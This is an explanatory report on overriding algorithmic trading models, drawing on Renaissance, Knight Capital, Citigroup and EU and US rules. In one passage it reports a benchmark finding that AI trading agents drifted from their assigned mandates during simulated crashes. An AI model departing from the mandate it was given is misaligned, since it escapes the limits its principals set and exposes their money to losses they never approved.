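Professional traders who build their own models can change them at any time, and they feel much the same temptation as Maria does. Most of their defences are habits and office rules, such as deciding in advance when to stop a model, running several models at once, and making decisions as a group. These defences can fail when losses are large. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm famous for refusing to override its models, cut its positions in August 2007 while its model was making unusually strong predictions.

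### Discipline for people who trust algorithms

Borch and Lange (2017), in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, examined how algorithmic traders try to control themselves. They interviewed 21 high-frequency traders in Chicago and New York in 2014, observed traders at work, and studied how-to books on high-frequency trading. The traders praised algorithms for having no emotions, but they had to discipline themselves not to "overadjust" an algorithm after it had lost or made money.

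An example with invented numbers shows why overadjusting is expensive. Suppose an algorithm offers to buy a share slightly below the market price and to sell it slightly above, and a trader sets the gap between the two offers. A wider gap earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades. The best gap in the long run is 4 cents, but on any one day luck makes a different gap look best, typically one a cent too wide or too narrow. A trader who resets the gap every evening to whatever would have worked best that day will typically be off by 1 cent, while one who uses the average of the best gaps from the last 100 days will typically be off by 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1 cents. If the lost profit grows with the square of the error, the first trader loses 100 times as much as the second.

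Traders can't leave their models alone for years, because their rivals adapt. In *Organizational Ignorance*, Lange retells a press report about researchers at the trading firm Citadel, who discovered that a competitor was outmanoeuvring their automated trader. The competitor's algorithm placed futures orders to entice firms like Citadel into trades, then cancelled them. A firm that discovers this has good reason to change its algorithm quickly. *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* argues that competition, together with a certain "stupidity" that high-frequency algorithms need, limits how far firms can automate trading. People therefore keep watching and adjusting the algorithms, which gives them many chances to make changes for bad reasons.

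### Attachment to one's own code

The traders Borch and Lange studied could also have the opposite problem, becoming attached to an algorithm they had written and keeping it running when it was failing. This seems related to the disposition effect, in which investors hold on to losing stocks. New fund managers tend to sell the losing stocks they inherit, and traders may likewise find it easier to switch off a failing algorithm that someone else wrote.

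Peter Brown, who later became chief executive of Renaissance, took over the firm's futures trading with his colleague Bob Mercer at the end of 2002. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), he recalls that they wanted to replace code that researchers had developed over a decade. They feared that announcing this would hurt morale, so they spent a good deal of time getting the researchers to come up with the plan themselves.

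A strict ban on overrides would prevent overadjusting, but it could make traders' attachment to their algorithms more harmful. A trader who can't bear to stop a broken algorithm could use the ban to justify leaving it running.

### Four ways to resist

One remedy that Borch and Lange describe, a written stopping rule, addresses both problems. The trader decides in advance what loss will end the experiment, and has no reason to stop before then. Choosing the limit is difficult. If a model's returns above cash follow a random walk with average μ and volatility σ, then:

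Chance of ever losing L from the start = e^(−2μL ÷ σ²)

In the version of Maria's program with a Sharpe ratio of 1, μ and σ are both 10 percent a year. The table compares this version with a worthless model that has the same volatility but earns no more than cash on average.

| Stop after losing | Chance that a sound model ever reaches the limit | Chance that a worthless model reaches it within a year |
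|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 62% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 15% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 2% | 5% |

With a 10 percent limit, Maria has a 14 percent chance of discarding a sound model, and about two-thirds of worthless models would still be running after a year. Writing the rule down lets her choose the limit before a loss frightens her, though it doesn't improve her evidence. High-frequency traders can set better limits if their algorithms earn steadier profits. At the same volatility but with a Sharpe ratio of 5, a sound algorithm has less than a 1 percent chance of ever reaching the 5 percent limit.

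Traders also told other people about their plans. A colleague who knows the stopping rule can object when the trader ignores it, and isn't attached to the code. Sharing plans is harder in a business that depends on secrecy, but Renaissance encouraged its researchers to share with each other while keeping its secrets from outsiders. In a 2010 talk that Alpha Architect (2013) transcribed in part, its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, described weekly meetings of all the researchers and pay based on overall profits. Researchers paid this way have less to gain from defending their own algorithm when a colleague's is better.

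Another remedy was to run several strategies at once. If Maria divided her money equally among four unrelated programs, each with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility, the combination would have a Sharpe ratio of 2. She would lose money in 28 percent of months instead of 39 percent, and the failure of any one program would matter less to her. The benefit shrinks if the programs lose money together, as many did in August 2007.

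The traders also started new algorithms with little money. This limits the damage an algorithm can do while its trader learns how it behaves, and it makes early losses easier to tolerate. But success on a small scale may not carry over to a larger one. Gregory Zuckerman, a journalist who wrote a book about Simons, explains in Bogleheads on Investing's *Bogleheads® on Investing Podcast 081* (2025) that some of Renaissance's early stock-trading methods made money on paper but failed in practice, partly because the firm's own orders moved prices.

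Borch and Lange see a parallel with the advice given to speculators in the 1930s, which also treated self-control as a skill to practise. High-frequency traders must keep some distance from their programs, as those speculators had to from the excitement of the market.

Interviews are good evidence of temptations that trading records don't reveal. A record might show that a trader changed a setting at 2.15 p.m., but not that the trader was frightened. Interviews are much weaker evidence of results, because traders may forget their interventions or describe what they think a disciplined trader ought to do, and traders ruined by their algorithms may no longer be available to interview. *Human vs. Machine*, a study of the disposition effect, cites Borch and Lange's interviews as a sign that programmers try to keep emotions and biases out of their code, but treats whether algorithms make more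 rational decisions as a separate question.

To measure what interference costs, a firm would have to record every trade its model recommended and compare the results with those of the trades the firm made. Borch and Lange's study makes no such comparison, so it can't show whether the four remedies raise profits. Its interviews are also more than a decade old. Traders whose programs learn rules from data may feel less attached to those rules, because they didn't write them, or they may become attached to the training method instead.

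### Simons's rule

Simons traded on his own judgement for years before he turned decisions over to machines. According to Zuckerman, the ups and downs upset his stomach. Simons told an audience in 2010 that someone who trades on judgement feels like a genius one morning and an idiot the next.

His main argument for obeying a model was more scientific. A firm can test a model on old prices, but it can't test a trader who follows the model only when he agrees with it, because nobody knows which trades he would have agreed with thirteen years ago. He concluded that "you just slavishly use the models", however smart or dumb the trades seem at the time.

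An override deliberately makes live trading differ from the tested model. Renaissance had already seen this kind of mismatch happen by accident. When Brown arrived in 1993, the firm's stock-trading simulator made money but the live system consistently lost it. Colleagues proposed reading the code carefully to make sure the two matched, but Brown thought that was hopeless. He and Mercer eventually rewrote the whole system. Zuckerman says one error they had to correct was an S&P 500 figure that had stopped updating.

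The firm's advantage on each trade was so small that vetoing single trades was also pointless. The host of Zuckerman's podcast interview, referring to the book, said that Renaissance expected to win on about 50.75 percent of its trades and made hundreds of thousands of them. At that rate, it would take about 18,000 trades for the firm's wins to be two standard errors above a coin toss. Over 200,000 trades, they would be nearly seven standard errors above. The firm could therefore be confident in its model even though no employee could look at one trade and tell whether it would win.

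Simons later attributed his success to the fact that he "never overrode the model", according to a New Yorker profile quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*. Brown lists "no interference" among the firm's principles, but says the firm cuts back on rare occasions because it thinks the model underestimates a risk.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative funds lost heavily while the wider stock market barely moved. The funds had bought many of the same shares and bet against many of the same others. When one of them sold, prices moved against the rest, and some of those sold too. The finance academics Khandani and Lo (2007) note that reported losses for the month soon ranged from 5 to 30 percent at some of the most consistently profitable funds. In a later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, they simulated portfolios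 built on five common measures of value and found signs that the selling had begun in July. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also temporarily withdrew money, which made matters worse. On 10 August, prices reversed sharply.

Renaissance was among the losers. Its $29 billion institutional stock fund had fallen 8.7 percent so far in August 2007, according to Burton (2007) in *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August*. In a letter reproduced in the forum discussion *RenTec's Quant Equity Fund down 8.7% for August*, Simons told investors that "our basic plan is to stay the course", though the firm might hedge some of its market risk.

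Brown's account of what happened inside the firm is quite different. He returned from a holiday to find Simons, Mercer and the head of risk control at the office. Simons was "really scared" and wanted to cut positions hard. The head of risk control agreed, and Mercer didn't object. The model was making larger predictions than Brown had ever seen. He thought that other funds' selling had pushed prices to absurd levels and that Renaissance should, if anything, buy more. The others outvoted him, but he persuaded them to cut more slowly. Prices then "came roaring back".

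Some of Simons's staff complained that the firm would have gained more "had Simons not overridden their trading system", according to Zuckerman's book, as quoted in Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019). Simons answered that he would make the same decision again.

Brown's account is the best evidence available because he was in the room, but he gave it 16 years later, after the recovery had proved him right. He doesn't say how much the firm sold or what the sales cost. He also recalls Simons telling him that he could be so aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. Brown might have been more cautious if he had been in charge alone.

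Seven years earlier, trusting the computer had gone badly for Brown. Before internet stocks crashed in March 2000, the head of risk control warned him that the firm's positions in them were too large. Brown told him not to worry, because the computer knew what it was doing. After three days of heavy losses, Brown offered to resign for failing to appreciate the risk. Simons refused, saying the experience had made him more valuable.

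In *Quake*, Igor Tulchinsky, founder of the quantitative firm WorldQuant, gives an account of August 2007 that favours intervention. The firm was six months old and had about a hundred algorithms, which he hadn't expected to fail together. After Monday's losses, he decided to start selling the entire portfolio on Tuesday, giving up the year's profits. He relied partly on intuition and partly on his memory of 1998, when he had held on too long after Russia defaulted on its debt. Losses elsewhere deepened on Wednesday. On Thursday he went back into the market with half the firm's capital, a day before the recovery. WorldQuant finished with what he calls a pretty solid year.

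Tulchinsky thinks those who hesitated to sell or sold into the recovery doubled their pain. Khandani and Lo point out that many funds made their losses worse by cutting risk during the week, and so missed part of Friday's rebound. These observations are compatible because selling early and returning early worked, while selling gradually into falling prices and staying out did not. But few people could have known on Tuesday that the recovery would come on Friday. Tulchinsky was right about when to sell and when to return, but his account is a single success described by the firm's own founder.

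Each fund could protect itself by selling, but every sale pushed prices further against the others. If all of them had held on, they would probably have lost less, but a fund that held on alone risked running out of money first.

### Does reducing risk count as an override?

Simons could defend his claim by saying that he left the choice of trades to the model and changed only how much money was behind them. This defense has some merit, because if Maria permanently halves the money behind her program, her Sharpe ratio stays the same and she hasn't replaced any of the program's forecasts with her own.

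Whether cutting positions counts as an override depends on when the decision is made. A person who halves every position this week and plans to restore them when things calm down is predicting that this week's trades are worse than usual. Brown's account suggests the model was predicting the opposite. The cut would have been part of the firm's system if it had followed a rule written before the losses, but it was decided by an office vote. That made it an override, which contradicts Simons's statement that he never made one.

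An override of this kind can still be prudent for a firm that trades with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own capital and $600 million of positions. The positions lose 5 percent by Wednesday, which costs $30 million and leaves $70 million of capital. The fund must now choose whether to halve its positions. Ignoring trading costs, its capital at the end of the week would be:

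| What happens next | Keeps its positions | Halves its positions |
|---|---|---|
| Positions regain 4% | $92.8 million | $81.4 million |
| Positions lose another 5% | $41.5 million | $55.8 million |

Halving costs the fund $11.4 million if prices recover. But if its lenders would force it to close once its capital fell below $50 million, halving keeps it in business through a second fall. A model built only to find profitable trades may not account for the risk of forced closure.

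Brown concluded that a firm should keep enough in reserve to hold its positions through losses, and he says his firm had more reserves by the crisis of October 2008. In the example, a fund that started with only $300 million of positions would still have about $71 million after both falls, without selling anything in a hurry. It would earn less in good times, but losses would put it under less pressure to override its model.

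Renaissance also stopped trading for a while during the Flash Crash of 2010, when Brown and his colleagues noticed absurd prices and long delays in their price data. This override had a more specific reason than fear of further losses, since a model can't be expected to trade well on late data.

Simons doesn't seem to have been unusually calm by nature. He told Zuckerman about watching a market fall on television in a hotel years later, when he had stepped back from the firm and was mostly investing for himself. He called his wealth manager to ask whether they should bet on further falls. At Renaissance he had had colleagues who could argue with him, and in August 2007 one of them at least slowed him down.

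### Changes nobody else knows about

All of these habits depend on people wanting to leave the model alone. An employee at Two Sigma, another large quantitative firm, had a different motive. In September 2025, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission brought parallel cases against the employee, a modeller named Wu, over unauthorised changes to the firm's trading models. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), Wu spent part of his compensation on a multimillion-dollar Manhattan apartment. When Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, he allegedly changed more of the models' parameters to hide what he had done. The firm fired him in 2024. The indictment charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

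The alleged motive was pay, so the case provides little evidence about fear or attachment. But it involves a form of override that is especially hard to notice. A colleague can notice that a vetoed trade is missing and ask about it, whereas a changed parameter can alter thousands of later trades that still come from the computer, so everyone else may believe they are faithfully following the model. A promise not to interfere doesn't protect against this. The firm needs to control who can change the live program, and it can run an approved copy alongside it to check that both choose the same trades.

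## When is it right to override a trading model?

Unlike the optimal algorithm in Pisa, a real trading model can break, and its market can change. Overriding it makes most sense when the software is faulty or when a person knows a specific fact that is missing from the model's data, and much less sense when the only reason is a run of losses.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl is best known for arguing in 1954 that formulas usually predict better than experts. He also gave the classic argument for overruling a formula, which Feddersen retells. In his example, a model predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction, however accurate the model is on average.

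A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, and the model has no data about it. The missing data matters because someone who corrects for a factor the model already includes counts it twice. Maria would make this mistake if she sold because the market had been falling, since her program already compares the price with its average.

Meehl also warned that people who are free to make exceptions make too many. Broken legs are rare, but a sore ankle or a rainy evening can seem just as decisive to someone looking for a reason to disagree.

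Maria can profit from a fact only if the market price doesn't reflect it yet. Spreading the news of a broken leg doesn't change whether the person goes to the cinema, but once traders know that a company has lost its biggest customer, its share price has usually fallen already. The most useful reasons to override a trading model are therefore often facts about the model itself, such as a fault in its data or an assumption that is no longer true.

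Seyfert, in *Automation and Affect*, gives two examples from automated trading. On 6 March 2015, the US government released its monthly jobs figures about 62 seconds late. A program that assumed they were already out could have traded on a false premise, so a trader needed to delay it or change its settings. The other example comes from a trader Seyfert interviewed. When there are takeover rumours about a stock, he moves his offers to buy and sell further apart, looks for more information, and as a last resort stops making offers. He only has to recognise that his algorithm may be setting prices for a situation that no longer exists, not predict whether the takeover will happen.

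### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

Sales forecasting provides a large record of people overriding a model. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts collected from four companies based in Britain. Software produced each forecast, and staff could change it if they knew, for example, that a promotion was coming.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that staff changed 75 percent of the software's sales forecasts. At three of the companies, these changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, where the error is the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. But if the software forecasts 600 units, staff raise this to 650 and the company sells 580, the change increases the error from 3.4 to 12.1 percent.

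The average gain was small, but it varied greatly with the size and direction of the adjustment. Big adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, over a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

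At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But its staff were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which is more than they expected to sell, so the comparison is unfair to them.

Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because they take courage to make. An employee who gets one wrong may have to explain it to a manager, so will usually have reliable information before making it. Many of the small adjustments seemed to be a way for staff to show that they were doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward adjustments to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

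In trading too, overrides probably help when they rest on solid information, and people probably make many without it. The findings about size and direction are less likely to apply. In a crash, selling everything can take less courage than holding on, as it did at Renaissance in August 2007, so a large override may reflect fear. A frightened trader is also likely to err towards selling, whereas the sales staff erred towards optimism.

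The sales staff also had the advantage of knowing about their company's promotions before customers did. A trader generally can't legally use the same kind of inside knowledge about a listed company, and news that everyone has seen is worth much less.

### Faulty, out of place or merely losing

A loss looks the same on Maria's account statement whatever caused it. To decide what to do, she needs evidence from somewhere else.

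| What is happening | What to check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The software is malfunctioning | Whether its orders match its own rules and data | Stop it at once, then look for the fault |
| The market has left the conditions the model was built for | Whether a particular assumption has become false | Reduce the money behind it, or pause the part that relies on the assumption |
| The model is merely losing | Whether the loss is within the limit set in advance | Leave it alone |

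A malfunction is usually the easiest of these to establish, because doing so requires no opinion about the market. If Maria's program tries to buy 1,210 shares when its own calculation gives 121, she can stop it without knowing whether the price will rise or fall.

AI trading agents can also malfunction less obviously, by straying from their instructions. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested 14 leading models as trading agents in simulated crashes and found that their trading drifted from their assigned mandates. Their largest drawdown averaged 26.2 percent, compared with 22.9 percent when a memory system brought them back to their mandate. This is a good reason to check an agent's trades against its instructions, but it doesn't show that a person would do the checking better, since the remedy in the test was automatic.

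A changed market is harder to identify, because markets are always changing in some way. Anyone who wants to intervene should be able to name the assumption that has failed. For example, a trading halt is a reason to step in if it means the program can't sell at the price it uses. A feeling that the market is different isn't enough, because someone could have that feeling in almost any bad month.

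If Maria finds neither a fault nor a failed assumption, the model is most likely sound but losing money, as sound models often do. She could still be missing something, so she also needs a stopping rule.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because its staff couldn't stop a malfunction quickly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

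The fault was in Knight's execution program, which took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

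In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, the day the scheme began, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" between about 8.01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9.30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

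After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

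Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the program could keep sending orders after the account passed it. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

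Technicians then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers began running Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the loss had grown evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. This estimate is rough because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

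Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure strongly supports being able to stop a program quickly, but not trying to fix one while it trades. An automatic check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it could have caught the fault sooner than anyone watching a screen.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure (SEC, 2013).

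### When the market changed in early 2020

US shares fell nearly 34 percent in 23 days as Covid-19 spread in early 2020, according to the Risk.net article *How adaptive models got AlphaSimplex through the Covid crisis*. Many trading models were working as designed, but in conditions very unlike those their designers had assumed.

*Quant Bust 2020* (Kakushadze, 2020) explains why even funds that bet equally on rises and falls lost money. Suppose the shares of two soft-drink companies normally move together, but one has just risen 2 percent and the other has fallen 2 percent. A fund buys the one that fell and bets against the one that rose, expecting the gap to close. This usually works because large long-term investors value similar companies in similar ways. In a panic, those investors sell index funds and futures in bulk without comparing individual companies, so the gap may not close. Their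 selling also overwhelms everyone else's trades. By Kakushadze's estimate, US shares lost about $12 trillion, while hedge funds that specialised in these balanced bets managed about $76 billion.

Renaissance's institutional stock fund aimed to lose no more than 4 percent for every 10 percent fall in the S&P 500. When the index fell 20 percent in the first quarter, the fund should have lost at most 8 percent, but it lost about 14 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Says Quant Models Misfired During March Mayhem*. The fund gained almost 5 percent in April. An investor who decided from the March figures that the model was broken and left would have missed that gain.

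Several firms intervened in their models' trading. The examples below come from Bloomberg's *Credit Quants Get Schooled After Liquidity Storm Upends Trading*, Bloomberg's *After Quant Bust 2020 Comes a Reckoning for Stock Math Wizzes*, and Burton (2020), *The losses continue to pile up for hedge fund king Ray Dalio*.

| Firm | What it changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Gave less weight to company data from before the virus | One fund narrowly ahead of its benchmark |
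| Robeco | Let managers decide when, or whether, to make some trades | Credit fund ahead of its benchmark and most rivals |
| HSBC | Cut one fund's risk target by 30 percent by early March | Fund up 2 percent for the year so far |
| Bridgewater | Cut risk in March, then spent over a month switching off and altering strategies | Main fund down 18.6 percent by August |

BlackRock's change is the closest to a broken-leg case. A model that relied on an airline's 2019 accounts could not account for its planes now being grounded. BlackRock could identify the outdated data and reduced their influence, without having to predict how the crisis would end.

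The timing is hard to get right. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund firm, seems to have lost by holding its positions at first and again by staying cautious for too long. Its founder, Ray Dalio, said in March that the firm had stayed in its positions because it didn't think it had an edge in trading the virus. He added that "in retrospect we should have cut all risk", according to Chief Investment Officer's *Flagship Bridgewater Fund Reportedly Tumbles 20% From Coronavirus*. Burton's sources inside the firm said that it did cut risk as the market crashed, but was slow to add it back. Bridgewater correctly recommended buying shares and gold, but had too little money in these trades to benefit much.

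To show whether intervening raised returns, each of these firms would have to report what its model would have earned if people had left it alone. Robeco's manager credited his fund's lead to its defensive holdings, not to his team's timing of trades.

Comparisons between whole groups of funds don't settle the question either. Bloomberg's *Flesh-and-Blood Hedge Fund Traders Prevailed in 2020’s Tumult* lists discretionary funds with huge gains, including one at Brevan Howard that rose 99 percent. But Bloomberg chose these funds after the fact, and funds that bet on both rising and falling shares returned 12 percent on average, less than the S&P 500.

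In *Hedge Fund Battle*, Rabener and Rogers compared 28 discretionary funds with 22 systematic ones, all of which aimed for returns that didn't depend on the stock market's direction. The systematic funds did especially badly in the Covid crisis. Rabener and Rogers attribute the gap between the two groups to the systematic funds' larger investments in certain types of shares, such as apparently cheap ones, that were already doing poorly. They see little evidence that people perform well in crashes.

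However, an index of 23 funds that used AI gained 2.11 percent in March, while hedge funds in general lost 6.11 percent, according to Wealth Professional's *Market turmoil forces AI funds to adjust*. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Study Finds Active Funds Flailed During Early Months of Crisis* (2020) reports that 74.2 percent of actively managed US share funds, most of which rely on human judgement, trailed the S&P 500 between 20 February and 30 April.

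Designers can also program a model to respond to changing conditions. At the investment firm AlphaSimplex, the trading system itself moved out of shares faster as the market fell. BlackRock's bond model required a stronger signal before trading when trading became expensive. A person has the advantage over a model mainly when nobody anticipated the problem.

### How often is a stop justified?

Even a supervisor who is good at spotting failures will usually be wrong to intervene if failures are rare. Suppose a model is truly broken on 1 percent of days. The supervisor stops it on 90 percent of those days, but also on 10 percent of normal days. Over 10,000 days:

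Justified stops: 100 broken days × 0.9 = 90

Needless stops: 9,900 normal days × 0.1 = 990

Share of stops that are justified: 90 ÷ (90 + 990) = 8.3 percent

The supervisor makes 11 needless stops for every justified one. Catching every failure would raise the share of stops that are justified only from 8.3 to 9.2 percent. Stopping the model on 1 percent of normal days instead of 10 would raise it to 48 percent. Requiring a fact that someone can check before intervening is therefore useful because it can reduce false alarms.

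A supervisor can be useful even if few of their stops are justified, because a failure can cost far more than a needless stop. With 11 needless stops for every justified one, intervening pays if a failure costs more than 11 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop cost a firm like Knight $1 million, 11 of them would cost $11 million, far less than the $460 million loss that the justified stop would prevent.

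Maria can do the same calculation. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, her program earns about $10,000 a year above cash on her $100,000, or roughly $40 per trading day. If moving into cash for a day and back costs another $20, a needless stop costs her $60. Stopping then pays if the average failure it prevents would have cost more than $660, about the size of an ordinary day's gain or loss.

This result holds only if she restarts the program the next day. With the same rate of false alarms, she would stop it about once every nine trading days. If each stop kept her out of the market for a month, she would spend around 70 percent of her time in cash and give up about $7,000 a year in expected returns. To keep the cost of cautious stops low, she also needs a rule for when to start again.

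Stopping a model is also much harder to justify when it is merely losing money. A malfunction can cost hundreds of times as much as a short pause, but a sound model that has just had a bad week is still expected to make money the next week. If Maria stops it, she prevents no malfunction and pays for another false alarm.

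## What control do regulators and brokers require people to keep?

Financial rules require firms to limit what a trading model can do and to be able to stop it quickly, but they rarely require a person to judge each trade. Brokers that let customers connect AI trading agents in 2026 took much the same approach. Having a person approve every trade may not be safer, because people can easily approve something without checking it, as a mistaken order at Citigroup showed.

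### The US market access rule

In the United States, the main requirement is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, or market access rule. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers a connection to one. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these brokers to systematically limit their financial exposure. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes.

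People have to set up and supervise these controls, but nobody has to approve an order that stays within the limits. Surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately after it happens, according to the copy of the rule on GovInfo, the US government's document archive. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

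The limits protect the broker and the market more than the customer. If Maria's program tried to buy 1,210 shares for about $500,000 with only $100,000 in her account, her broker should block the order. But this rule does not require the broker to stop the program from buying 121 shares at a bad time or following a strategy that no longer works.

Recent guidance has been about making the limits work. In *Market Access Rule* (2026), FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed common failings, such as exempting some types of order from price checks, setting unreasonable limits, and relying on a supplier's controls without understanding them. It had listed nearly the same failings a year earlier. Knight Capital's 2013 settlement was also over breaches of the market access rule.

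### The European rules

The European Union's equivalent is Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls the kill switch essential for managing risk. Britain kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

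Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, such as Knight's unwanted purchases. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to plan how to shut down an algorithm and deal with the positions it leaves.

Firms must have automatic limits that work before anyone uses the off switch. They must block orders that are too large or too far from a set price range, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how many times a strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must turn itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

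RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its own limits have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader can't send it alone.

Both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must also watch the trading as it happens, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. Firms must record who made each important change to their trading software and who approved it, which would make secret changes like those alleged at Two Sigma easier to trace.

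ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) gives supervisors non-binding guidance on applying these rules. It treats trading as algorithmic if a computer has chosen an order's price, size or timing, even if a person authorises each order. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, provided the trader then decides everything about the order and places it without an algorithm.

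The briefing also distinguishes automatic hard blocks, which stop an order and can't be overridden by the trader, from automatic soft blocks, which give a warning the trader can dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones. ESMA also warns firms not to let traders get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces.

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It recommends that they consider new tests after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

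### An envelope around the algorithm

Rules like these restrict an algorithm from the outside. In *Constructing Envelopes*, Marti, Lawrence and Steele call such a boundary an envelope and describe how Americans built one around high-frequency trading between 2009 and 2016. At the start of that period, high-frequency trading made up more than 60 percent of transactions on US stock markets, and few outsiders understood how it worked.

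The first of the envelope's three layers was a shared view of what counted as harm. In July 2009, the FBI arrested a former Goldman Sachs programmer for stealing trading code, and the publicity led senators, journalists and economists to ask whether high-frequency trading was fair to small investors. The second layer changed how regulators governed the algorithms' inputs and outputs, and the third changed how people used the algorithms in practice.

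Nobody had to understand the algorithms completely to do this. The politicians knew little about the technology, but they could object to its effects. Specialists then worked out what caused those effects, and regulators had the authority to act.

Marti and colleagues drew on 1,512 newspaper articles, nine congressional hearings and 39 interviews. These sources are good evidence of how the limits came about, but they can't show whether small investors got better prices as a result. The campaign was about fairness between investors, so it did little to address whether people use their own trading models well.

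### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but ended up with an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share-index units instead of the box for the order's value. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The trader then checked only the figure that normally showed the order's value. Because a price feed was down, the program had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the order's actual value.

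At 8.56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks, counts 65 hard blocks among them; the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning should have shown the order's total value, but because of the missing prices it showed only that the value "cannot be found".

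The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without scrolling down. A second pop-up then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Trader's two approvals | None | $196 billion |
| Checks on entering the execution program | $7 billion | $189 billion |
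| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Trader's cancellation at 9.10 a.m. | About $25 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94 percent of the order. The execution program also limited the damage because it was spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain soon fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

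Some of the automatic controls were missing or too loose. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none until after the accident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the Covid crisis and never reviewed it. In 2022, FINRA warned US brokers about a similar problem, telling them to make sure they reversed temporary changes to their limits.

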